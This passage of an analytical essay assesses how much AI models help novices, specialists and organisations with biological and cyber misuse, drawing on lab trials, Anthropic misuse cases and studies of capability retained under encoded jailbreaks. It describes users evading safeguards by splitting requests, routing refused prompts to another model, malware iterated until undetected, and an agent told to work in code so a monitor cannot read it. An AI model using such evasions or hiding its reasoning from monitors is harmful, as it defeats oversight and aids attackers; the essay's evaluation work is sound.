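A task can also be too easy to reveal any uplift. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and fairly basic procedures. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. If the control group nearly always succeeds, a model has almost no room to improve the results. A moderate gain is also hard to detect if the control group nearly always fails. Choosing a task of the right difficulty is hard when even virologists overestimate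 novices by a factor of four or five.

Another part of the gap comes from the users. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than novices using the same models. The novices overruled good advice, asked the wrong questions or left out information the model needed. Written tests avoid this problem because experts write the questions in the correct technical terms, whereas a novice at a bench may only be able to report that something looks cloudy. A researcher who helped run Active Site's trial explains in the METR post that trials like it measure what a model can do together with how well people use it.

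There is only weak evidence that the novices would have done better by using the models more. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, though photographs could have helped with troubleshooting. Neither the number of photographs nor the overall amount of use predicted success on the cell task. Between the second and eighth weeks, belief in the models fell among the people who used them and rose among the people who couldn't.

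The length of the trials may also matter. A model finds in seconds what might take someone hours to find by searching. In a two-day exercise, that saving can decide how much of the plan gets written, but over eight weeks the internet group has time to catch up. This would fit the results, in which the model group requested its first materials sooner and finished the cell task earlier but had no clear lead in overall completion. The longer trial is the better guide to how much a model would help a harmful actor who is in no hurry, but speed itself helps one who might give up or get caught.

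Manual skill is probably part of the explanation too, but a gap of this kind can appear in tasks that require none. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* tested people at several skill levels on complete attacks against computer systems. Most of the differences between people with and without AI were not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks. Long tasks with many ways to fail are difficult to finish and to measure, even when they are done entirely on a computer.

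For these reasons, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that text-based tests make AI-enabled biological weapons plausible without giving strong evidence that amateurs could build them. That is a fair reading of the planning and test results, which are better at showing that a model lacks dangerous knowledge than at showing what happens when it has it. By 2026 they were no longer much use even for ruling out dangerous knowledge, because all 13 open models in Reflection's comparison scored between 48% and 61% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. Beam and Kimi K3 had the top two scores, one point apart, but 17 of the 20 novices who used them for planning scored zero.

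### The upper limit for an encoded answer

No trial has tested encoded answers on novices in a laboratory, but Active Site's result allows an inference about them. Its participants received ordinary, readable text from models with the filters switched off. For the same model, user, task and content:

uplift(coded answer) ≤ uplift(plain answer)

Someone who receives a coded answer has to decode it first. Perfect decoding only recovers the plain answer, and any mistake in coding or decoding makes the result less useful. For plain answers from mid-2025 models, the best estimate was a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, and the upper end of the interval was 2.62. Coded versions of the same answers should therefore have helped these novices no more than the plain ones did, and probably less.

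The reanalysis gives a further reason to expect encoded output to help less. Many participants failed because the advice was wrong, and decoding it perfectly would not have corrected it. A novice would also find it harder to tell whether a strange instruction was the model's mistake or their own decoding error. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and they would probably have asked fewer questions if every reply had been in code.

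A coded answer can still be harmful despite this limit. If the safeguards would otherwise have led the model to refuse, a jailbreak that extracts the content in encoded form could give the actor nearly as much uplift as plain text would.

The limit also depends on a fair comparison. Turning off the classifiers doesn't necessarily undo a model's own training to refuse, though this was probably a minor issue for Active Site, because its tasks were ordinary laboratory exercises. For a request that a model would normally refuse, the plain-text answer used for comparison has to come from a model without any safeguards, like the one in Anthropic's planning trial. Otherwise an encoding that gets past the refusal could appear to help more than plain text. The limit applies only to text that a person reads and acts on, not to files that a machine can run.

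### Why newer models could do better

The figure of 2.62 in this limit applies to the models of mid-2025. Participants began with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks of the trial left, and Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. One of the people running the trial counts four major model releases while it was under way. The inequality between coded and plain answers should still hold for a newer model, but 2.62 is no longer a safe figure for the right-hand side.

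Findings about language models tend to go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the findings had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Most of those that disappeared described model errors, such as inventing references. The finding that models give novices the wrong materials is of this type, and the reanalysis suggests that it is already weakening.

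A newer model can also help similar people achieve more, at least in software. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make a computer program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task involved no laboratory work, so the figure may not apply to biology, but it does show that a trial of an older model can greatly understate how much a newer one helps.

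Better models don't make every step easier, however. In September 2026, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. The agents saw the records a laboratory had at the time and had to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier results well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but they did not apply it unprompted. A novice is unlikely to know what hint to give. Following an established procedure, though, may require much less of this kind of judgment than these research decisions did.

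After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only slow progress. Their median prediction for the model group's success rate was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many failures began with a wrong choice at the computer, so they may have attributed too much of the result to poor manual skills. Parry and colleagues also asked how a larger effect would change the forecasters' estimates of risk. If a new trial found 25% success with models and 5% without, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters thought a fivefold difference in laboratory success would roughly double the risk of such an outbreak, which also requires people to want to do harm, obtain materials and stay hidden.

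The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. In a personal view published by METR, one of the researchers who ran it argues that similar trials should test several models at once about twice a year, and that finding people who can organise them is harder than finding the money. Until someone repeats the trial with current models, the evidence on how they can help novices with laboratory work consists of better advice, better test scores and one result from the summer of 2025.

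## Who gains most from a model's output?

The laboratory trials measured what novices gain from a model. But the same answer might go to a trained specialist, an organisation with staff and equipment, or directly to a machine that runs it, and each of these lacks something different.

| Recipient | What the output could supply | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Facts, a procedure, the next thing to try | Manual skill, materials, telling good advice from bad |
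| Trained specialist | An unfamiliar method, help with faults, faster writing and analysis | Materials, time, parts of the job outside the specialty |
| Organisation | Extra labour, especially for software and paperwork | Management, secrecy, physical testing |
| Machine | Instructions it can carry out without a reader's skill | Hardware, a target, someone to start it |

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, similarly distinguish between human users. They think people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field can use a model to fill a gap in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. These are expectations more than measurements, and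 the review recommends that future evaluations report uplift separately for each group.

### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, is the most detailed public evidence on real users. It covers Claude misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from dating scams to weapons work. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they don't show what misuse is typical.

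Five cases concern biology: three involved research on viruses, and two involved venoms or toxins. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. Nothing in its account suggests that they needed Claude to teach them laboratory work. What they got from it varied a lot:

- One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of the company's weakest models over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical, covering data analysis and the planning of studies.
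- Another user had a much stronger model, Opus 5, draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments.
- A third wrote progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague.

The vague reports are a real example of abstract output, but the user who asked for them already knew the missing details. An evaluator who saw only the reports could easily underestimate how much information the user had.

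Claude's help with the grant application saved a lot of time, but its effect on the chance of success is harder to judge. A scientist who could have written the application alone in a month would have been only slightly delayed without help, while one who couldn't have written a convincing application might never have got the money. In its section on cyberattacks, Anthropic describes uplift as speed, scale and depth, which is broader than a change in the chance of success. Anthropic also had no comparison group of similar scientists working without Claude, so its judgments about how much the model helped are informed estimates.

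Anthropic could see messages, account details and some of the routes by which users reached its models, but not the laboratories. One online platform served dozens of life scientists through a service that doesn't retain their conversations, and its developer arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic didn't say which other model the platform used or whether that model answered the requests. Claude's refusals are therefore weak evidence of how much help these researchers eventually received.

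Anthropic's filters stopped the first grant application in that platform's case, although Claude later gave editorial help with the project's research papers. The filters also kept another researcher on weaker models. In the other three cases the work went ahead with little or no interference, so headlines that say the company "blocked" the research are only partly right. Anthropic says it designed the filters mainly to stop novices from obtaining known biological weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

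Experts disagreed about what the scientists were doing. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story by Volz, quotes two people who reviewed the report before its release. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

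Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was much more doubtful. Gounder quotes him as saying that the evidence can't establish what relationship, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. The pathogens were current public health threats, and military institutes also study diseases to protect their own troops. He would want to know about the researchers' publications, their funding and whether the country had an active weapons programme. A disguised account might indicate secrecy, but it might also mean that a scientist in a blocked country wanted the best available tool. Another expert, who asked to remain anonymous, thought the users could be legitimate researchers getting around geographic restrictions.

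Koblentz's reading fits the evidence better than Weber's. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, also told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus research into a weapon. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are fairly good evidence of what trained scientists want from a model, but they can be evidence of uplift on a harmful task only if somebody was attempting one.

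### Missile software in Yemen

The intentions are much clearer in a case from northern Yemen, where a group was developing a guided rocket and two types of missile. Anthropic does not name the group, but the Associated Press's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that the Iran-backed Houthi rebels control the area, and Volz writes that the context makes clear the report refers to them.

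The group used Claude Code, a programming tool, in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software, the code that steers and stabilises a vehicle in flight. They ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

Anthropic says the users in this case and three other weapons-development cases already had access to the hardware and expertise in it. The Yemeni group seems to have had people who knew about rockets but too few programmers. The title of GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026) fits the software work but would overstate the evidence for missile-making as a whole.

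The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, the group returned to Claude to find out why. The fault may have been in the software, the hardware or the way the two worked together. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon, but it had only a limited view of the wider programme. The failed test is weak evidence that the help was small, because without the software the group might have had nothing to test. Livermore's first bombs also failed, and the laboratory learned from them. Nobody outside the group knows how far it would have got by hiring programmers or using another model, so no one can quantify the uplift.

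In other weapons cases in the report, users also needed labour more than missing knowledge. A user whom Anthropic associates with a Chinese defence manufacturer had Claude write a proposal of more than 200 pages, then criticise each draft in the role of a hostile reviewer. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau automated much of a clerk's job. Organisations like these can use such help immediately because they already have the people and equipment to act on it. A model could now ease a staff shortage like the one that slowed the British bomb programme, though mainly in work done on a computer.

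### Are novices or specialists the greater danger?

One argument for focusing on novices is that there are far more of them, and a model has much information they lack. Much safety work follows this reasoning. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic designed its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons capable of mass casualties. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates yearly deaths from epidemics that lone attackers might cause, and stresses that all its forecasts are highly uncertain. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 national security experts who saw lower barriers for less-skilled actors and states as AI's main threat. The survey shows that the worry is common, but it doesn't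 measure how much novices gain.

The opposing argument is that specialists are more likely than novices to notice when a model's suggestion is bad, and can complete a good one and carry it out. They also still have things to learn from models, since OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists on troubleshooting in their own specialties.

Expertise may also help a user get past safeguards. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who was building spyware. Claude refused the user's openly malicious requests nine times out of ten, but the safeguards were less reliable when the user broke the work into smaller tasks that looked harmless. Splitting up the work this way requires knowing what the tasks are and how to put the results together, which is much easier for someone who understands the whole job.

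The two arguments are partly about different quantities. For a group of people who all attempt a task:

added successes = number of people × average uplift

Suppose a shawl pattern raises the chance of finishing a shawl from 0.1% to 0.3% for each of 10,000 beginners, and from 30% to 50% for each of 100 experts. Each group will finish about 20 more shawls.

A small change in the beginners' uplift would decide the comparison, but it would be almost impossible to measure. A trial would need roughly 8,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3%. The largest laboratory trial had 153 people in total. The comparison also depends on how many people in each group would attempt something harmful, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

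Successes can also differ in size. Chan and colleagues suggest that states may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much. They also suggest that even a modest improvement could matter more when a state combines it with specialist staff, private data and advanced equipment. A lone beginner who succeeds might manage only the simplest version of a task.

The number of trained users in the September report doesn't prove that specialists gain most from a model's output. Filters stop many crude requests before they become cases worth reporting, and the 30-day search covered only state institutions, where most users would be professionals. The report also focuses on the platform's most sophisticated users, so it could include few novices even if the platform has many.

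The two sides also draw the line between novices and specialists in different places. A "basic technical background" could include a biology student, whom Chan and colleagues would expect to gain more than someone with no training. This middle group is probably the most worrying for complete instructions, whether in plain words or in code, because they have enough absorptive capacity to use the instructions but don't already know them. An outline would favour specialists more. Neither argument deals with output that needs no skilled reader.

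### When a machine runs the output

Written instructions depend on a reader to interpret them, notice what is missing and do the work. A working program removes much of that burden because the programmer's choices are already in the code, and the user can benefit from them without understanding them. The user still needs some skill to install the program and use it sensibly, but less tacit knowledge than written instructions require.

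Software also makes trial and error cheap. If each attempt has a probability *q* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts works is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. At a minute each, they take 20 minutes, while 20 two-week experiments run one after another would take 40 weeks. The 20-minute figure assumes that an automatic test can recognise success, which is often realistic for a program. The Yemeni group could simulate a flight on a computer, but they had to launch the rocket to find out whether it worked.

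An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia used this kind of repetition. Its AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps, checked whether security products could detect the group's malicious software and, if so, altered it until it went undetected. That group was already skilled, but less capable attackers also gained. Anthropic describes a hacktivist with stolen access keys and several individual criminals who attacked many victims. It says these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours.

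Anthropic found a similar pattern in a broader sample of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Anthropic concluded that orchestration, or how well someone coordinates the work, now separates low-risk from high-risk actors better than technical skill does. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malware or other offensive tools.

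These figures show what attackers used AI for, but not how often they succeeded or what they could have done without it. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. RAND's controlled trial of cyberattacks, by contrast, found few significant differences between people with and without AI. Both results could be right. A trial participant has to break into the system the researchers provide, while a criminal can scan thousands of systems and attack the weakest, so even a low success rate can produce many victims.

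People still chose targets in these operations and reviewed what the software had stolen, and a program that runs perfectly can still fail against a well-defended system. But a company has limited power to take back executable output once it works. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local computers with a local AI model, so Anthropic could stop Claude from developing it further but couldn't switch it off. Before Anthropic banned its accounts, the Yemeni group had likewise built simulation tools that worked offline.

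If the user has the key, a computer can automatically decode an encoded program and run it. But an ordinary computer can't run an outline such as "a triangular shawl with a leaf motif" until someone or something fills in the missing choices.

### Agents and automated laboratories

AI agents may be able to make some of those choices. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that develop advanced AI. Its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) identifies two main risks when agents use specialised biology software. Agents could lower the barrier for people without expertise, and they could help sophisticated users design or improve biological threats beyond what either the agents or the software would allow alone.

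Biology software often expects inputs in a technical format and returns results that a beginner can't interpret. An AI agent could choose the right program, prepare the input and explain the result in ordinary language. This would supply part of the knowledge that a novice lacks, and the novice might never have to read the technical material. The Frontier Model Forum cites a June 2026 assessment in which agents could already handle initial steps in choosing and operating such tools.

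Agents could also reduce the protection that an abstract answer gives. If an agent correctly makes the choices an outline leaves open, a beginner may do almost as well as an expert on the computer-based part of a task. But an agent that can do this might not have needed the outline. The original answer would then provide little uplift, even though the agent made the user much more capable.

Physical work is harder to hand over, although researchers have automated some of it. Chan and colleagues describe a robotic system that planned and carried out routine cell culture about as well as people do by hand. They also describe tests in which a robot assembled DNA by following scripts written by a language model. In another project, an AI system helped junior researchers complete gene-editing experiments. Cell culture and DNA assembly were both tasks in the Active Site trial, so these results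 suggest that the manual part of the barrier could fall, as it did with PCR. They don't show that a novice could obtain such a system, set it up and recover when it failed.

The Frontier Model Forum expects that remotely accessible automated laboratories will further reduce the need for expertise. It also warns that greater autonomy would leave fewer people to notice or interrupt harmful work, and that agents may ignore or disable the safeguards in individual tools. Monitoring single replies would miss much of this, because the warning signs may appear only across a long series of actions. The brief calls its findings preliminary and relies heavily on expert opinion, so it is more useful for deciding what to test than for judging what agents can already do.

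If laboratories of this kind become common, a harmful actor may rely less on manual skill and more on access to a laboratory. The person would still have to pay for the work, obtain materials and get an order past the laboratory's checks. The Forum also recommends that DNA suppliers screen what customers order. This screening doesn't depend on whether a design reached the customer in plain words, in code or through an agent, but suppliers will have to keep updating it as AI produces sequences that look less like known threats.

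## How much of a model's ability survives a jailbreak?

A coded answer helps its reader at most as much as the same answer in plain words, and a jailbreak may also make the answer itself worse. A model that has to work through a disguised request or reply in an unfamiliar notation can make mistakes it would not make in an ordinary conversation. Souly and colleagues noticed in 2024 that jailbreaks, especially those with unusual encodings, often seemed to make models less capable. A large loss would mean that ordinary test scores overstate what a jailbroken model can do for a harmful actor, while developers can't count on a small one for protection.

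To measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's ability, a researcher needs to test the model on questions with known answers, both with and without the jailbreak, and compare the scores. Reading a dangerous answer isn't enough, even with an expert's help, because the model might have answered just as badly without the jailbreak.

### Teaching a model to refuse arithmetic

In April 2025 Nikolić and colleagues met both needs by making models treat harmless questions as forbidden. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, 1,000 school mathematics problems and some harder competition problems. For some tests they told the model in its standing instructions not to discuss the subject, and for others they trained it on examples of refusals. They also reworded school problems so that the model's existing safeguards objected, such as by asking it to add up bombs. Because the odd wording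 might itself confuse the model, they wrote another version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers. Their measurements separate getting an answer from getting a correct one:

success rate = P(the model answers)

jailbroken utility = P(the answer is correct | the model answers)

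jailbreak tax = (base utility − jailbroken utility) ÷ base utility

Base utility is a model's accuracy before researchers train it to refuse. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 knitting questions correctly. Researchers then train it to refuse knitting questions. When they jailbreak it, it answers 500 of the 1,000 and gets 300 right.

| Quantity (invented example) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
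| Success rate | 500 ÷ 1,000 | 50% |
| Base utility | 800 ÷ 1,000 | 80% |
| Jailbroken utility | 300 ÷ 500 | 60% |
| Absolute fall in accuracy | 80 − 60 | 20 points |
| Jailbreak tax | (80 − 60) ÷ 80 | 25% |

The 500 refusals don't affect the tax. Leaving them out makes sense if an attacker can simply ask again, but it can understate the loss if the jailbreak works mainly on easy questions. If the model would normally have got 90% of the 500 questions it answered right, the real loss on them is a third rather than a quarter.

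Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak that reduced accuracy the most cut it by up to 92% on mathematics, although it was good at getting the model to answer. One problem asked how much more cargo one worker would earn than another, and the model correctly answered 20 kilograms. When the researchers changed the cargo to contraband and jailbroke the model, it wrote out detailed working but applied some of the pay rises to the wrong shipments and answered 7. A judge that checked only for refusals would have counted this as a successful jailbreak.

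Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy. One countered the researchers' instruction to refuse, and the model's accuracy returned to normal, so making the model refuse had not damaged its abilities. Jailbreaks that got answers equally often could have very different effects on accuracy.

Nikolić and colleagues also found no sign that more capable models lost less accuracy. Among three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3.1, the largest lost about as much as the others. The loss didn't rise steadily with difficulty either. The most damaging jailbreak removed over 80% of accuracy on the hardest competition problems and even more on the school problems. The only Claude model in the study, Claude 3.5 Haiku, lost up to 26% on the reworded problems.

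### Stronger Claude models lose less

Some jailbreaks still caused large losses at the start of 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two jailbreaks that disguised both the request and the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and to 49% under the other, which are losses of 56% and 34% by the formula above. The questions have four options, so 32.3% is not much better than guessing. But the gap between the two jailbreaks worried the researchers, who warned that attackers could probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

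Four months later, another Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), showed how much the answer depends on the model. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of biology and science questions. Nineteen of the jailbreaks relied on codes, and most came from people trying to break the safeguards of real products, including outside testers whom Anthropic pays for each weakness they find and specialists at the British and American government AI institutes. Nikolić and colleagues had used published academic methods instead.

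The averages below come from the accuracy figures in the study. The last row is for Opus 4.6 with maximum "thinking", which lets the model reason at length before it answers.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with one | Absolute fall | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 points | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 points | 24.3% |
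| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 points | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 points | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 points | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 points | 7.7% |

The relative loss is the average of five percentages, one for each set of questions, so dividing the absolute fall by the accuracy in the same row gives a slightly different figure. People can easily confuse the relative loss with the absolute fall. For the weakest model, "jailbreaks reduced accuracy by a third" and "jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 20 points" describe the same result.

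Uplift depends on how good the jailbroken model is compared with whatever else a harmful actor could use, which neither measure quite captures. On every set of questions, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking was more accurate under an average jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 was without one. Someone who already had unrestricted use of a model like Sonnet 4.5 could therefore gain by jailbreaking the stronger one. Between the top and bottom rows, ordinary accuracy rose by 22 points and jailbroken accuracy by 36, so the gap between them narrowed.

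The last two rows also show that the loss shrinks with more reasoning, not only with newer models. Opus 4.6 without extra thinking lost almost exactly as much as Opus 4.5, but giving it more room to reason cut the loss from 11.4% to 7.7%.

### Reading a code and thinking in one

Much of the difference between weak and strong models comes from whether they can read the code, since a model that misreads a question is unlikely to answer it correctly, even if it is good at biology. In transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and success at decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not.

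The loss of ability from jailbreaks that didn't use codes dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then mostly stayed in single digits, while the loss from complicated codes shrank more gradually. Long disguises give the model more to keep track of, and the loss rose with the amount of text a jailbreak added to the question, whether or not it used a code.

Decoding is only part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Guo, Sleight and Roger, who found that models struggled to reason in a cipher even when they could translate it accurately.

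This would explain why performance fell more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that need only recall. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning each set of questions needed by comparing the models' ordinary accuracy with and without reasoning before they answered.

| Questions | Gain from reasoning first | Relative loss, Haiku 4.5 | Relative loss, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking |
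|---|---|---|---|
| Biology facts related to hazards | 1.1 points | 33% | 2% |
| Laboratory protocols | 6.8 points | 30% | 0% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 7.5 points | 32% | 6% |
| DNA cloning problems | 17.2 points | 31% | 25% |
| Graduate-level science | 24.7 points | 39% | 6% |

Averaged over all the models, performance fell by 21.8% on the graduate-level questions and 12.0% on the factual ones. The weakest model lost about a third on every set, presumably because it often failed before it could start reasoning. The strongest models generally lost more on the sets that needed more reasoning. But five sets of questions are very few for finding a trend, and they differ in length, subject and format. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. On Nikolić and colleagues' mathematics problems, which all needed reasoning, the loss didn't rise steadily with difficulty.

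The cloning problems account for two thirds of the strongest model's absolute fall in accuracy. Excluding them would cut the headline figure, its average relative loss, from 7.7% to about 3.5%. They are also the least reliable part of the data. The scores are consistent with a set of only 33 problems, in which case a single problem moves the result by three points. The problems are unusually long, and encoding makes them much longer, so it's hard to tell whether the model lost accuracy because cloning takes several steps of reasoning or because it had to read so much encoded text.

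### What a multiple-choice answer leaves out

Multiple-choice questions can hide part of the loss, because a model that has understood nothing will still get some of them right. With four options, and if the model guesses whenever it doesn't know:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

Here *k* is the share of questions the model can answer without guessing. On the factual biology questions, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. Solving for *k* gives a fall from about 76% to 40%, a relative loss of 47%. For the strongest setting, the correction only changes the loss from 2% to 3%. Guessing therefore makes weak models' losses look smaller than they are, and the real gap between weak and strong models is probably wider than in the published figures.

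The multiple-choice format matters even more for encoded output, because the model only has to pick the right letter to score a point. In about half of the study's prompting strategies, it chose that letter in a separate final step, after seeing the options in plain text. The study's catalogue lists only eight of the 28 jailbreaks as disguising the reply; most of the codes hid the request. The results are good evidence that strong models can understand a coded question, but weaker evidence that they can write a long, accurate answer in code.

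A long answer is likely to contain more errors than a short one. Suppose a model gets one word in 200 wrong when it writes in a code. A 1,000-word answer would contain five wrong words on average, and fewer than one answer in 100 would have no errors. Readers can usually work out a misspelt verb from the rest of the sentence, but not a wrong number.

Zhu and colleagues tried ten prompting strategies with each jailbreak and reported the best result, to imitate an attacker who adjusts the wording until the model performs well. No single strategy was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. An attacker with a real harmful request has no answer key, so they can't tell directly which strategy worked best, but they could practise on harmless questions first, as the researchers did. Choosing the best of ten also favours lucky scores, particularly on the small cloning set. The researchers chose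 the ordinary model's score the same way, so luck should inflate both scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Tests on harmless questions also miss a kind of partial refusal. A model may give a vague or watered-down answer to a jailbroken dangerous request without refusing outright, which it has no reason to do with an ordinary biology question. Nikolić and colleagues tested jailbreaks on models that were actually refusing, so their design covers part of this problem. Zhu and colleagues measured how much ability the model loses when a request is disguised, and assumed that the loss would be similar for harmful requests.

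### Does the trend hold outside Claude?

The two main studies conflict on whether more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. The only evidence from models not made by Anthropic suggests that they don't. Zhu and colleagues expect their trend to hold in other model families, but they tested only Claude and call for replications.

The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. On hazard-related biology questions, the largest LLaMA model scored 82.8% without a jailbreak in 2025, and Haiku 4.5 scored 82.2% on a similar set in 2026. If those scores are comparable, all the LLaMA models were at or below the bottom of the range Zhu and colleagues studied, and the improvement may begin only above that level.

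The studies also used different jailbreaks. In the 2025 study, the largest losses came from methods in which another model rewrote the request. Rewriting can drop or distort details needed to answer the question, and a more capable target model can't recover lost information. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and codes, which mostly preserve the question. A code can be reversed, so a model that is better at reading it should recover more. Encoded and abstract output differ in the same way, except that here the model is the reader.

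Other research supports parts of the newer result without replicating it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found heavy losses on Opus 4, but it covered only two jailbreaks, and two of its researchers, Jerry Wei and Zihan Wang, also worked on the newer paper. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on 20 harmless chemistry tasks under one jailbreak than without it. That test was small and also used Claude, but it shows that even a fairly weak model may lose nothing if the jailbreak suits it.

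An average over 28 jailbreaks can be a poor guide to risk, because an attacker needs only one that works and most of the 28 don't get past the filters that Anthropic now uses. Several complicated codes that sometimes do get past them reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. But the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues consider the strongest reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking by only 2%, and versions of it that were better at evading the filters didn't reduce accuracy any further. So a defender can't assume that stronger filters will force attackers to accept worse answers.

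### Small losses in long tasks

Even a loss of a few percent compounds over a long task, as the odds did in the earlier ten-step example. If a jailbreak costs a fraction *t* of accuracy at each of *n* independent steps, the chance of getting them all right shrinks to this share of its former value:

remaining share = (1 − *t*)ⁿ

If a jailbreak causes a 7.7% loss in accuracy at each of ten steps, the chance of a fully correct result falls to about 45% of what it was without the jailbreak. With a 2% loss at each step, it falls to about 82%. Both figures assume that nobody notices a mistake. An actor who can check each step, or ask the same question several times and compare the replies, would lose less.

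Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test of longer work with 30 open-ended biology tasks, in which an AI agent had to search for information, divide up the work and write a final answer. The agent used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, so refusals should have had little effect on the result. Without a jailbreak, it scored 58.6%. Under nine jailbreaks, five of them codes, it lost an average of 40% of that score, leaving about 35%. The researchers put the same model's loss on the question sets at 8% to 15%.

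The 40% is a rough figure, since losses ranged from under 2% for one jailbreak to over 75% for another. The agent was supposed to stay in code throughout so that a monitor couldn't read what it was doing, but it kept slipping back into plain text. It might have done even worse if it had stayed in code. On the other hand, the test used jailbreaks adapted from ones designed for single questions, and one of them did badly because it distracted the agent from its instructions. An attacker who designed a jailbreak for agents might lose much less. The test is a good reason not to apply the single-question results to agents, but it doesn't establish that agents are protected.

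### What a safety case can assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might write one for an AI assistant. Hired testers try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer) and records how long the testers took. The developer then separately estimates how much the model would increase the risk from novices if they had to spend that long getting answers.

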